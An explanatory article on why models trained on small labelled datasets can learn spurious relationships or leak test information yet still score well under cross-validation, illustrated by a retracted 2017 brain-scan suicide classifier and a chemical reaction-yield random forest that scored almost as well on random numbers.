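# Why black-box models trained on small labelled datasets learn spurious relationships that survive cross-validation

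## What cross-validation measures and what it leaves out

Analysts usually judge a machine-learning model by how well it predicts data held back from training. The most common method is cross-validation, in which an analyst splits the data into parts, trains the model on all but one, tests it on the one left out, repeats this for each part, and averages the results. Analysts commonly take a good score as evidence that the model will also work on new cases.

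A model can pass cross-validation while relying on a spurious relationship, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the data at hand but not in the conditions where people want to use the model. *Theory-guided Data Science* (Karpatne, Atluri and colleagues, 2016) describes this problem in the natural sciences. It focuses on black-box models, which are flexible learned predictors, such as random forests or neural networks, whose reasons for a prediction nobody can read directly. Scientific problems often involve many variables and few labelled examples, and those few may not represent the relationship under study. A model can then pick up spurious relationships that look "deceptively good" in training, testing and even cross-validation, but that generalise badly beyond the labelled data. One of the paper's examples is Google Flu Trends, a model that estimated flu cases from search queries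 and later overshot by more than a factor of two.

### Training and scoring a model

In supervised learning, each row of data pairs some measurements, the features, with an answer, the label. A row might hold a patient's blood values and a diagnosis. A learning algorithm searches for a function of the features that comes close to the labels, and a loss function measures how far each prediction is from its label. *Cross-validation* (Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2021) lays out the standard formal set-up, in which the rows are independent draws from a single probability distribution P and the quantity of interest is the expected loss on one more draw from P.

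A model's loss on its training rows is a poor guide to its loss on new rows. The *Cross-validation* chapter of the user guide for scikit-learn, a Python library, points out that a model that simply repeated the labels it had seen would score perfectly but predict nothing useful on new data. K-fold cross-validation therefore tests each model on rows left out of its training. The analyst shuffles the n rows and divides them into K equal folds, often five or ten. She trains a model on all the folds except the first, then records its loss for each row in the first fold. She repeats this for every other fold, so that each row is a test row exactly once. The cross-validated error is the average of the n losses.

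Four measures of success recur in the cases that follow:

- Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct.
- Balanced accuracy is the share of correct predictions within each class, averaged over the classes. A fraud detector that passes every payment as legitimate has a high accuracy but a balanced accuracy of only 50%.
- AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.
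- R², for numerical labels, is one minus the ratio of the model's squared error to the squared error of always predicting the mean. A perfect model has an R² of 1, and a model worse than the mean has a negative one.

A cross-validated score from a small dataset is less reliable than it looks, even when every row is an independent draw from P. Bates and colleagues proved that, for ordinary least-squares regression, cross-validation estimates the average error of models trained on many hypothetical datasets from the same population better than it estimates the error of the model the analyst actually has. The usual error bars are also too narrow, because each row is used for both training and testing, which makes the errors in different folds correlated. In a simulation with 90 rows and 1,000 features, only four of which mattered, intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time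 missed it 31% of the time.

### Splitting the error in two

Cross-validation depends heavily on the assumption that training, test and future cases all come from P, which scikit-learn's guide says "rarely holds in practice". The same assumption justifies shuffling the rows before splitting them. In *The worst of both worlds*, Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues list the belief in a fixed relationship between features and label among the most commonly cited weaknesses of applied machine learning.

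Let P now stand for the sampled conditions: the places, times, sources and ranges of values from which the labelled data came. Let Q stand for the conditions of use. Then for any model

error under Q − cross-validated error = (error under P − cross-validated error) + (error under Q − error under P)

This holds because the error under P is added once and subtracted once. The first bracket is the estimation gap. It includes chance and leakage, which is information about the test rows or their labels reaching the model before the test. It also includes a usually small effect in the direction opposite to leakage, because each fold's model trains on fewer rows than the final one. More independent data and a cleaner procedure shrink this gap.

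Neither of those helps with the second bracket, the conditions gap. Two worlds could have the same P but different Qs. An analyst in either world would collect the same kind of data, make the same folds and get the same scores, although the model might work in one world and fail in the other. Random splits, which ignore where, when and from whom each row came, therefore cannot reveal the conditions gap, however many the analyst makes.

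Importance-weighted cross-validation, which Sugiyama and colleagues proposed in 2007, is a partial exception. It multiplies each test row's loss by the ratio of its density under Q to its density under P. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) describes the result as asymptotically unbiased under covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the relationship between inputs and label does not. The method requires information about the inputs under Q, which has to come from outside the labelled data, and it does not correct for changes in the relationship itself.

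Shuffling can also destroy evidence in the data. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) notes that shuffling is "something that we do, not something that Nature does for us". The paper gives the example of a classifier trained to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows stand in green pasture and most of the camels in desert, so the network learns to classify the landscape and then fails on a cow on a beach. Suppose the photographs came from two countries, with 80% of cows on pasture in one and 90% in the other. Keeping the two sets separate reveals that the link between cows and pasture varies from place to place, which is a reason to distrust it. Pooling and shuffling them hides this variation and leaves only a strong correlation.

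### A worked example with two features

Suppose a dataset has two yes-or-no features. Feature A matches the label 75% of the time everywhere. Feature B matches it 95% of the time in the sampled conditions, but only 50% of the time, no better than chance, where the model is used. Feature B is a shortcut, meaning that its relationship with the label is spurious even though it holds in the sampled conditions.

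| Model relies on | Expected cross-validated error | Error under P | Error under Q | Conditions gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0 points |
| Feature B | 5% | 5% | 50% | 45 points |

With 200 independent rows, the standard error of an observed agreement rate p is the square root of p(1 − p)/200, or about 3.1 percentage points for A and 1.5 for B. The 20-point difference between the features is nearly six times its own standard error of about 3.4 points. If the two features err independently, the chance that A comes out ahead is below one in ten million. An analyst who chooses by cross-validation will choose B and do 25 points worse in use. With 2,000 rows from P, the standard errors fall to about 1.0 and 0.5 points, and the wrong choice becomes even more certain.

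Giving the model both features does not help. If the two labels are equally common, then when A and B disagree, B is right about six times as often as A under P (0.95 × 0.25 against 0.05 × 0.75). The most accurate rule for the sampled conditions is therefore to always follow B, so a flexible model that fits P well will ignore A. This is not overfitting in the ordinary sense, because the relationship the model has learned is real under P.

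In *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) found something close to feature B in two disused German mines. They trained neural networks to locate a smartphone user from small distortions in the Earth's magnetic field. In the first mine, median precision across 112 model settings was 0.992 on a random split, 0.797 on a phone that had supplied no training data, and 0.532 when both the phone and the person carrying it were new.

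Some networks also took the phone's attitude (roll, pitch and yaw) as input. In the first mine, adding attitude to networks fed the three components of the magnetic field raised precision by a median of 0.167 on the random split but lowered it by 0.087 on a new phone. In the second mine, the changes were a gain of 0.010 and a loss of 0.202. After Platte and colleagues excluded a deliberately impoverished input that failed in all three tests, a setting's rank on the random split was unrelated to its rank with a new phone or a new person. Their figures mix the two gaps, though, because neighbouring stretches of the recordings overlapped by as much as 99.86%. The random split therefore put near-copies of test rows into the training data, and this leakage explains some of the fall from 0.992.

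The ranking of models can survive a change in conditions. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original recipes as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the order of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues split the drop into parts much as above and attributed most of it to the difference between the old and new distributions. They found little evidence that years of tuning on the same test images had caused it. The change was mild, since the new images came from the same sources and were only slightly harder, and it affected all the models similarly. The A/B example goes wrong because the change ruins one feature but not the other. A cross-validated score doesn't show which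 kind of change a model will face.

### Rows and independent groups

The example assumed 200 independent rows. Real datasets often contain many rows from each of a few patients, hospitals, regions or seasons, and rows from the same source resemble one another. The number of independent groups can therefore matter far more than the number of rows.

Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, give an approximate conversion. If N rows come in groups of average size m, and rows within a group have correlation ρ, the effective sample size is about

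N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If a dataset contains 600 short brain-wave segments, 20 from each of 30 people, and the correlation ρ between segments from the same person is 0.6, the formula gives an effective sample size of 600/12.4, or about 48. As ρ approaches 1, the effective sample size falls to 30, the number of people. Since analysts rarely know ρ, Baygin and colleagues advise treating the number of groups as the main measure of sample size whenever the model will be used on new people.

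Shortcuts are also easier to find when the data come from few groups. Suppose the rows come from six clinics, three that treated only ill patients and three that treated only healthy ones, and each row has 1,000 yes-or-no features, such as machine settings, that are constant within a clinic but vary between clinics at random, with even odds. Each feature has a 1 in 32 chance of perfectly separating the ill clinics from the healthy ones, in one direction or the other, so about 31 of the 1,000 will do so by luck. A model that used any one of those 31 would score perfectly on a random split, however many rows each clinic supplied. With 30 clinics, the expected number of such features would be about 0.000002.

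A random split misses this because it puts rows from every group in both the training and test sets. In ten-fold cross-validation of the brain-wave data, a typical test row has about 17 of the same person's other 19 rows in the training set. A flexible model can then learn traits that identify the person and associate those traits with the person's diagnosis. Little, in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*, describes this as confounding between identity and diagnostic status. Repeating the split a hundred times gives a more stable estimate of performance on the same easy task of predicting new rows from people already in the training set.

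The usual remedy is a leave-one-group-out test, which repeatedly tests the model on a whole group absent from training. In the clinic example, this would lower the score to about 50%, because half of the features that fit five clinics by luck fail on the sixth. Which groups to hold out depends on the intended use. In *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) ask that validation data relate to the training data in the same way as future clinical data will. But three hospitals allow only three trials of moving to a new hospital, which is too few to characterise hospitals in general. Leaving out one patient at a time from a single hospital gives no information about any other hospital.

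### Keevers's case against relying on cross-validation alone

*Cross-validation is insufficient for model validation* (Keevers, 2019), a report for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, argues that cross-validation cannot serve as a universal validation method because it assumes independent, identically distributed samples and cannot detect when that assumption fails. Analysts can adapt it, but only if they already know how the data are structured. In Keevers's example of a model that predicts students' marks, leaving out one student at a time estimates how well the model will do for new students at schools already in the data, while leaving out one school at a time estimates how well it will do at new schools. A random split mixes the two tasks in proportions that depend on how the data were collected.

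Keevers also considers what the dataset leaves out. If someone trains a model of personal income only on men, cross-validation will measure its accuracy for men, which may be far from its accuracy for women. If all the fertilised crops in an experiment also stood in sunny plots, a model based on sunlight and one based on fertiliser can fit the data equally well but imply different effects of fertiliser. The two-part identity does not cover faulty labels, because both of its brackets measure error against the labels as recorded. Where experts dispute the labels, as with psychiatric diagnoses that doctors later redefine, Keevers treats test accuracy only as a check on consistency.

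He still thinks the method works well for structured problems with objective measures of performance, and gives chess and go as examples. Structure seems to matter more than an objective measure, because the label and the measure in the A/B example are undisputed and cross-validation still leads to the wrong feature. Chess also has rules that stay the same from one game to the next.

For everything else, Keevers recommends checking where the data came from, designing the data collection in advance, planning the analysis before running it, and inviting review from outside the team. He also recommends using a model only in the situations it was validated in, and monitoring it after release. Restricting the model's use keeps Q close to P, and monitoring collects data from Q, so both act directly on the conditions gap.

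## A brain-scan classifier trained on 34 people

In 2017 Marcel Just, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, and six colleagues reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* that a classifier could recognise young adults with suicidal thoughts from their brain scans with 91% accuracy. They tested it on 17 people with such thoughts and 17 without. According to Retraction Watch's *High-profile paper that used AI to identify suicide risk from brain scans* (2023), the paper made international headlines and was cited 134 times before its authors retracted it in April 2023.

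The cause was leakage. The team had chosen the classifier's features using data from the same people it then used for testing, so the cross-validated score overestimated performance even on new people of the same kind. The error is therefore part of the estimation gap, and a better analysis of the existing data could have exposed it.

### The 2017 study

Just's team wanted a test for suicide risk that did not depend on what patients report, because nearly 80% of patients who die by suicide deny suicidal thoughts in their last contact with a mental health professional. They recruited 79 young adults, 38 with current suicidal thoughts and 41 healthy controls. Each participant lay in an fMRI scanner, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow, and thought about 30 words, each shown for three seconds. Ten words concerned suicide, ten were positive and ten were negative. The list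 appeared six times in different orders.

The main analysis left out more than half of these people. The researchers kept only participants whose scans were clear enough for a separate program to identify, with reasonable accuracy, which word they were thinking about. Seventeen people with suicidal thoughts and 20 controls met this standard, and the researchers dropped three controls at random to make the groups equal.

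They then reduced each scan to a few features. First they found clusters of voxels, the small blocks that make up a brain scan, whose responses to the words stayed similar from one showing to the next. Then they ran a stepwise search for the words that best separated the two groups. They started with the single word that gave the highest accuracy, kept adding whichever word helped most, and stopped when another word made the accuracy worse. This left six words: "death", "cruelty", "trouble", "carefree", "good" and "praise". A similar search left five places in the brain, which gave 30 features per participant, one for each combination of word and place.

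The classifier was Gaussian naive Bayes, which fits one bell curve to each group for each feature. For a new person, it multiplies the heights of each group's curves at that person's values, as though the features were independent, and picks the group with the larger product. Just's team gave both groups' curves the same width, which reduces the calculation to comparing a weighted sum of the features with a threshold. This model is about as inflexible as classifiers get, and hardly a black box, but the search that chose its inputs was flexible.

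To test the classifier, the researchers trained it on 33 people, predicted the group of the remaining one, and repeated this for all 34. It was right about 15 of the 17 people with suicidal thoughts and 16 of the 17 controls. They also reported several other tests:

| Test | People tested | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts or none, leaving out one person at a time | 34 | 91% |
| The same, leaving out eight from each group, averaged over 1,000 random splits | 16 per split | 76% |
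| Past suicide attempt or none, leaving out one person at a time | 17 | 94% |
| 21 people with suicidal thoughts whose scans had been too poor for the main analysis, against the original 17 controls | 38 | 87% |
| Past suicide attempt or none, among the same 21 people | 21 | 62% |

Just's team read the 87% as a replication. Dukart and three co-authors objected, in *Towards increasing the clinical applicability of machine learning biomarkers in psychiatry* (2021), that the test included the 21 excluded patients but not the 24 excluded controls. The excluded scans were noisier, so a classifier that tended to label noisy scans as suicidal would have got most of the 21 right without detecting anything about suicide. Only noisy scans from healthy people could have shown this.

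The last test in the table is cleaner because the 21 new people included both those who had attempted suicide and those who had not. Accuracy fell from 94% to 62%, with 13 of the 21 classified correctly. Coin tosses would do at least that well about one time in five.

A conventional analysis in the same paper compared the two groups one voxel at a time and found no significant difference, even for the six chosen words. The team attributed this to the method, which cannot detect patterns spread across several locations. This explanation is reasonable, but it left the classifier's accuracy as the main evidence that the groups differed.

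### From the first criticisms to the retraction

Soon after publication, researchers on Twitter questioned the small sample, and in 2018 a letter to the journal raised the possibility of bias in the methods. The authors defended their work and replied that a larger trial was under way.

Dukart and his co-authors also reran the released code, varying six settings one at a time while holding the others fixed. These included the minimum cluster size, the number of voxels to start from, and a manual step that copied a cluster for one control participant. The original paper and the code's documentation presented all six as ad hoc choices, made without any search for the best value. Yet every setting was already at the value that gave the highest accuracy, and even small changes often lowered accuracy substantially. If each setting had only two options, six independent choices made without looking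 at the accuracy would all be the best ones just one time in 64.

Just, Cherkassky and Brent (2021) published a reply alongside this critique. According to Retraction Watch, they acknowledged the limits of the sample size but rejected the criticisms, and again pointed to their larger study.

By then the journal already had a second critique. In 2020 Timothy Verstynen, another psychologist at Carnegie Mellon, was looking for examples of prediction models to use in a data science course. He noticed that the paper described its feature selection inconsistently, which suggested that information from the held-out people was reaching the model. He and Konrad Kording of the University of Pennsylvania worked with the released code and could not reproduce the result. The authors learned of these problems by email in April, and that summer Verstynen and Kording submitted a formal comment to the journal.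 The authors wrote a rebuttal, and both texts went through peer review.

Just, Pan and colleagues never published that rebuttal. While revising it, they confirmed that their method was flawed. In their *Retraction Note* (2023), which all seven original authors signed, they wrote that the stepwise procedure had overestimated the accuracy because "the features of the classifier were tuned to that particular dataset". They withdrew the accuracy figure and the conclusions based on it, but not the idea behind the study, which they planned to test again on new data.

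Simon Eickhoff, the senior author of Dukart's critique, told Retraction Watch that he saw "no fundamental difference" between his concerns and those of Verstynen and Kording. He would have preferred to leave the paper online with both critiques attached. Verstynen complained about the delay, since the journal had known of the problem for about half the time the paper had been published.

### How choosing features first creates accuracy from nothing

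Cross-validation is supposed to prevent a model from being tested on cases it has already seen, and the 2017 team did train each classifier without the person it was about to judge. The trouble came earlier. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman explain it with a simulation in their textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning* (2009):

1. Create 50 cases, 25 in each of two classes, and give each case 5,000 features that are nothing but random numbers. No feature has any connection with the class, so the true error of every possible classifier is 50%.
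2. Using all 50 cases, calculate how strongly each feature correlates with the class, and keep the 100 features with the strongest correlations.
3. Cross-validate a classifier that uses only these 100 features.

The cross-validated error comes out at about 3%.

Over 50 cases, the correlation between a random feature and the class varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.14. The 100 strongest of the 5,000 features are the top 2%, and their correlations average about 0.38 in size. At that correlation, the averages of the two classes lie about 0.8 standard deviations apart, and a cut-off halfway between them classifies only about 66% of the cases correctly. But the 100 features misclassify different cases, so a classifier that combines them cancels most of the errors. The apparent distance between the classes grows with the square root of the number of features, to about eight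 standard deviations, which is enough to separate them almost perfectly.

Leaving out five cases at step 3 does not remove the illusion, because those five were already used to choose the features at step 2. Each feature was chosen partly because its values in those five cases happened to match their classes. The classifier then learns the direction of each correlation from the training cases, and the correlation runs in the same direction in the test cases.

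The remedy is to repeat step 2 in every round, using only that round's training cases. The selection still finds 100 features that correlate with the class in those cases. But these features have no systematic relationship with the class in the held-out cases, because those cases had no influence on the selection. The error therefore returns to its correct value of about 50%.

In 2002, Christophe Ambroise and Geoffrey McLachlan showed the same effect in real gene expression data, which record the activity of thousands of genes in a small number of tissue samples. Other researchers had reported that a handful of genes could classify tumours with almost no error. When Ambroise and McLachlan reanalysed two published datasets and chose the genes again in each round, the cross-validated error was no longer zero.

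### Sampling error and the best of many models

A classifier can also score high on a small test set by luck, even without leakage. If it guesses, the standard error of its accuracy on 34 people is 8.6 percentage points, so a useless classifier will quite often score 60%. But 31 correct answers out of 34 is 4.8 standard errors above chance. Guessing would do that well about once in 2.6 million attempts, and Just's team reported a P value below one in a million. That calculation is roughly right for a single classifier fixed in advance, but it does not apply to one whose features were chosen by searching the same people's data.

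Trying many models and reporting only the best one can also produce a high score. With 50 test cases, the standard error at chance is 7.1 percentage points, so the best of 100 independent, useless models will score about 68% on average. Each score is an unbiased estimate for a model chosen beforehand, but the highest score overstates accuracy when it is the reason the model was chosen.

If the 2017 study's search tried every remaining word at each step, it compared 30 single words, then 29 pairs, and so on until a seventh word failed to help, for a total of 189 sets. If these sets had been independent classifiers with no predictive ability, the best would have averaged about 73% accuracy on 34 people, well below the study's 91%. The actual search could have inflated accuracy further because each step started from the previous winner and kept whatever luck had made it win, much as the textbook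 simulation combines many small coincidences into a large one. The search for places in the brain added to this effect, and so did the choice of settings, if Dukart's results are a guide. Some real difference between the groups may also have contributed.

### Nested cross-validation

To choose features or settings without inflating the model's score, an analyst can place one cross-validation inside another. *RobustModelMaker* (Barnard, 2026) describes this nested cross-validation and a Python tool that carries it out. The outer loop divides the data into folds as usual. Within each outer training set, an inner cross-validation compares the candidate features and settings. The analyst then trains a model with the best candidates on the whole outer training set and scores it once on the outer test fold, which was not used in any of these choices.

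In the 2017 study this would have meant putting one person aside and running the whole search on the other 33, with an inner leave-one-out loop to score each candidate set of words. The classifier would have predicted the group of the person put aside only after the search had finished, and the researchers would then have repeated everything for the next person. They would also have had to recompute the voxel clusters inside the loop, because they had computed them separately for the two groups and so had already used the labels. The search for words would have needed about 212,000 model fits (34 × 189 × 33). An ordinary computer could do this in minutes with a classifier this simple, but the same procedure can be impractical for large neural networks.

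Each outer round may choose different features, so the final score measures the whole procedure, not one list of words. Barnard cites experiments by Vabalas and colleagues in which ordinary cross-validation gave inflated accuracies on small samples, and the inflation grew as the analyst tried more settings. Nesting removed the inflation but made the scores more variable.

Nested cross-validation protects only against bias from choices made inside the loop. If a researcher sees a disappointing outer score, changes the minimum cluster size and runs everything again, the people in the outer test set have influenced the model. Dukart and his co-authors therefore recommend minimizing human intervention and finally testing the model on new people, with every setting registered in advance.

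Even when the accuracy estimate is sound, the selected features may not be meaningful. When many features carry similar information, a small change in the data can change which ones are selected. Barnard's tool therefore uses stability selection, which repeats the selection on many random subsamples of the training data and, by default, keeps only the features that appear in at least 70% of the runs. Just's team had drawn psychological conclusions that depended on which six words were selected as well as on the accuracy, for example that "death" evoked more shame in people with suicidal thoughts and "trouble" more sadness.

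### The larger study of 2026

In March 2026, Just, Mason and colleagues published their new study, *Neural Representations of Death-Related Concepts Identify Conceptual Alteration of Self*. According to Dolan's *How “mindreading” AI detects hidden suicidal thoughts* (2026), they scanned 89 people with suicidal thoughts and 65 healthy controls, and the accuracy was now about 57% to 61%.

With 154 people, the standard error at chance is about 4 percentage points, so 61% would be good evidence against guessing and 57% would be rather weak evidence. The baseline is 50% if the figures are balanced accuracy, but 58% if they are plain accuracy, because 58% of the sample was suicidal and a rule that labels everyone suicidal would be right that often. With either baseline, the signal is far weaker than the 2017 paper suggested, and Dolan reports that it is too weak for clinical diagnosis. The researchers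 also excluded another 77 participants whose attention had wandered, so the result applies to people who can concentrate on the task for 25 minutes.

The words that distinguished the groups also changed. Five of the six words selected in 2017 were positive or negative, and only "death" came from the suicide list. In 2026, only the suicide-related words distinguished the groups, while the positive and negative words did no better than chance. The new study used a somewhat different set of words and concentrated on brain regions involved in thinking about oneself, so it was not an exact replication. But we would expect this result if the original search had mostly picked up chance patterns in the data from 34 people.

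### Getting more out of a small test set

Even without leakage, a score from a few dozen people is imprecise. Gaël Varoquaux, a specialist in machine learning for brain imaging, warned in *Cross-validation failure* (2018) that even a score from 100 people has error bars of about 10 points in either direction. Dukart and his co-authors, citing this and other work, say that stable accuracy estimates require several hundred participants.

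Repeating the split helps up to a point. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, start from a standard formula. If one random split gives a score with variance σ², and the scores from two splits of the same data have covariance τ, then the average over K splits has variance

σ²/K + τ(K − 1)/K

The first term shrinks towards zero as K grows, and the second approaches τ. More splits cannot reduce the variance below τ, because they reuse the same cases. An older rule of thumb sets τ to σ² times the share of data in the test set. If a fifth of the data is held out, this rule implies that adding splits can reduce the variance by no more than a test set five times as large would.

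Eve and colleagues found that the benefit of repeated splits can be greater. On medical images and language tasks, 20 splits reduced the noise in the evaluation as much as a test set up to about 11 times larger. In simulations, 200 splits were equivalent to a test set about 5 times larger for one kind of model and 15 times larger for another. These gains only make the estimate more precise. The 2017 team averaged over 1,000 random splits to get its figure of 76%, but if it had already chosen the words and places using all 34 people, every split contained the same leak.

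Some researchers use a single hold-out set to save computing time, which is especially risky when that set also guides the choice of settings. Buturović (2026), in *On Cross-Validation for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Learning Image Classifiers*, tuned neural networks on chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. Each time, he tried 50 configurations and picked the best one using a fixed fifth of the images, a new random fifth for every configuration, or five-fold cross-validation. He then compared the winner's validation AUC with its AUC on thousands of images not used in the tuning.

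With 100 images for development, the gap between the two AUCs was 0.11 to 0.15 smaller under cross-validation than under either kind of hold-out. With 3,000 images, it was only 0.01 to 0.03 smaller. The best-of-many effect explains cross-validation's advantage. A fifth of 100 chest X-rays is 20 images, only about five of which show pneumonia, so much of the best score from 50 attempts is due to luck. Drawing a new fifth for each configuration was usually even worse, since a configuration could then win because its images happened to be easy.

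Cross-validation needed about five times as much computing, and the models it chose were generally no better on the test images than the others, but it gave the developer a better idea of how good the model was. Eve and colleagues cite an analysis of 10,963 studies of machine learning in healthcare, fewer than 14% of which reported using cross-validation.

### Eight kinds of leakage

The mistake in the brain-scan study is common. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected 22 papers in which researchers from 17 fields had documented errors in their own literature. Leakage appeared in all 22, and together they identified 294 affected papers. Kapoor and Narayanan regard this as a lower bound, because fields use different names for the same errors and most of the reviewers had read only the papers and not the code. They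 sort the errors into eight kinds:

| Kind of leakage | Example |
|---|---|
| No separate test data | Scoring a model on the rows that trained it |
| Preprocessing the training and test data together | Copying rare cases to balance the classes before splitting, so that copies land on both sides |
| Selecting features on the training and test data together | The search for words in the 2017 brain-scan study |
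| Duplicate rows | The same record in both the training and test data |
| Illegitimate features | Predicting high blood pressure from the use of blood-pressure drugs |
| Temporal leakage | Training on later data to predict earlier events |
| Dependence between training and test rows | Tissue images from one patient on both sides, in a study meant for new patients |
| A biased test sample | Leaving borderline cases out of a test of autism diagnosis |

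Knowing how cross-validation works is not enough to catch all of these. Whether a feature is legitimate depends on what a doctor or forecaster would know at the moment of prediction. Dependence between training and test data can also be hard to see, as when chemical reactions in the two sets share components. In the last kind, the test sample differs from the population of interest, but no information passes from the test data to the model, so it is a case of the conditions gap rather than leakage in the narrower sense used here. Kapoor and Narayanan include it because it also inflates the estimate of performance, but they note that earlier work did not count it. Their total of 294 may therefore include some papers without leakage in the narrow sense.

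They propose that researchers fill in a "model info sheet" of 21 questions. Researchers have to explain why the training and test data are properly separated, why each feature is legitimate, and why the test data match the scientific claim. Reviewers can check the answers only if the code and data are available and they know enough about machine learning to spot a wrong answer.

Kapoor and Narayanan also tested how far leakage can change a field's conclusions. Political scientists had begun to predict civil wars from features such as national income and type of government, using random forests and other flexible models. Several papers reported that these models far outperformed logistic regression, an older method that passes a weighted sum of the features through a fixed curve to get a probability. They searched systematically and found 124 papers, 12 of which predicted civil war, used separate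 test data and shared complete code and data.

Four of the 12 papers contained leakage, and they were the only four that claimed a large advantage for flexible models. All four had appeared in leading journals. One filled in missing values for the training and test data together, and two others reused a dataset with values already filled in this way. Filling in values like this can carry information between the training and test data. If the outcome is used to estimate the missing values, the estimates can even contain hints about whether a war began. The fourth paper used proxies for the outcome as features.

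Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors and reran the comparisons. In three cases the flexible models were no better than logistic regression. In the fourth, their advantage in AUC shrank from 0.14 to 0.01. The leaks had raised the scores of both kinds of model, but they raised the flexible models' scores more because those models could fit the leaked information better. Leakage had therefore changed the ranking of the models, which was the subject of the papers.

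Sampling error was a separate problem in the same field. Nine of the 12 papers compared models without any significance test or measure of uncertainty. One of the papers without leakage reported an AUC of 0.85 for a new model, but its test data contained only 11 outbreaks of civil war. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.95 and found that the model was not significantly better than any of the paper's four baselines.

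## Reaction yields predicted from random numbers

In 2018 chemists at Princeton University and the drug company Merck trained a random forest to predict the yields of chemical reactions. Its R² was 0.92 on reactions held out from training. Two researchers in San Francisco then replaced all the chemical information in the dataset with random numbers, and the forest did almost as well.

The brain-scan classifier scored well because of a mistake in the analysis, but the reaction-yield models scored well because of the experiment's design, which combined a few dozen chemicals in every possible way. A random split then tests a model on new combinations of chemicals it saw in training, and a model can predict their yields without any chemical information.

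### Four thousand reactions from 45 chemicals

Ahneman, Estrada and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting reaction performance in C–N cross-coupling using machine learning*, studied the Buchwald–Hartwig reaction. It uses a palladium catalyst to join an amine to an aryl halide, a ring-shaped molecule carrying a halogen atom such as chlorine or bromine. Drug chemists use it often, but it tends to work badly on molecules that contain an isoxazole, a five-membered ring in which nitrogen is bonded to oxygen. Making hundreds of such molecules would have been impractical, so the team added separate isoxazoles to ordinary reactions and measured how much each one interfered.

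A robot ran the reactions on three plates of 1,536 tiny wells. The design combined one amine with 15 halides, 4 ligands (molecules that bind to the palladium and adjust its behaviour), 3 bases and 23 additives, giving 15 × 4 × 3 × 23 = 4,140 reactions. Control runs brought the total to 4,608. About 30% of the reactions gave no product. Removing the control runs and every reaction involving additive 7 leaves 3,955 reactions, according to *When Yield Prediction Does Not Yield Prediction* (Voinarovska, Kabeshov and colleagues, 2023).

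The team described each reaction with 120 descriptors, numbers such as atomic charges, orbital energies and vibration frequencies that software calculated from the chemicals' structures. It then trained several kinds of model on a random 70% of the reactions. On the other 30%, the random forest had an R² of 0.92 and a root-mean-square error of 7.8 percentage points of yield. Linear regression did much worse, even when it was trained on 70% of the reactions and the forest on only 5%.

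In a harder test, the team trained the forest on reactions with the additives from the first two plates and used it to predict the yields of reactions with the eight additives on the third. The paper gives an R² of 0.83, which the group's later publications correct to 0.81.

Four of the forest's five most important descriptors concerned how readily the additive accepts electrons, so the team suspected that some isoxazoles themselves react with the palladium. In the laboratory, the isoxazole with the highest value of the top descriptor reacted with palladium within an hour, and the one with the lowest value did not.

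### A rerun without the chemistry

Kangway Chuang, a postdoctoral researcher in Michael Keiser's lab at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), read an early online version of the paper. According to UCSF's *Training computers to think more like scientists*, he found flaws in key graphs and tables within days. He and Keiser helped the Princeton group fix minor bugs in its code, and the group published an erratum. Chuang and Keiser still wondered whether the random forest model was using chemistry at all.

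To find out, they ran a negative control, which repeats the test with the supposed signal removed. A sound model should fail it. They replaced each chemical's descriptors with random numbers drawn from a bell curve, using the same numbers for that chemical in every reaction. They also tried one-hot encoding, which gives each chemical its own column, with a 1 if the chemical is present and a 0 if it is not.

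On the random split, both versions scored almost the same as the chemical descriptors, and their overall scores on the third plate's eight additives were also similar. In *Comment on "Predicting reaction performance in C–N cross-coupling using machine learning"*, Chuang and Keiser (2018) concluded that the experiment could not distinguish a model trained on chemical features from one trained on random ones. Keiser told UCSF that chemical features might still matter, but that "this machine learning study has failed to prove it".

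### What a random split leaves in the training data

Each additive occurs in 15 × 4 × 3 = 180 reactions. A random 70/30 split puts about 126 of these in the training data and 54 in the test data. An additive would be missing from the training data only if all 180 of its reactions landed in the test data, and the chance of that is less than one in 10⁹⁴. Every test reaction therefore uses chemicals that also occur many times in the training data.

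The simplest model that exploits this starts from a baseline yield and adds or subtracts one amount each for the halide, the ligand, the base and the additive. One chemical of each type can serve as the reference, so the full design needs 1 + 14 + 3 + 2 + 22 = 42 free parameters. The training data contain about 2,900 rows, or 69 for each parameter, which is plenty to estimate them well. Dropping additive 7 hardly changes this ratio.

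Adding up the separate effects of the reaction components isn't enough to reach an R² of 0.92. *The challenge of balancing model sensitivity and robustness in predicting yields* benchmarked models on the same dataset and reported an R² of about 0.69 for least-squares regression on a standard set of molecular descriptors, and above 0.90 for random forests. The difference comes largely from interactions, such as an additive that lowers the yield more for one halide than for another.

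A forest can also learn these interactions from random numbers. Each of its decision trees splits the data by whether a feature lies above or below a threshold. If every additive has its own random number, two thresholds are enough to isolate any one additive, and two more on the halide's number isolate a particular pair of halide and additive. Each pair occurs in 12 reactions, about eight of which are in the training data. Because the random numbers identify the pair, the tree can look up the yields of those eight reactions and predict the other four largely from them.

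This lookup table is a shortcut because an additive's name predicts yields in the sampled conditions, but the names of 23 additives contain no information about a 24th. For a chemist who wants to fill in missing combinations of the same 45 chemicals, the random split is a fair test and the lookup table is a useful model. The score is misleading as evidence about new chemicals, and the split would then count as leakage under Kapoor and Narayanan's list.

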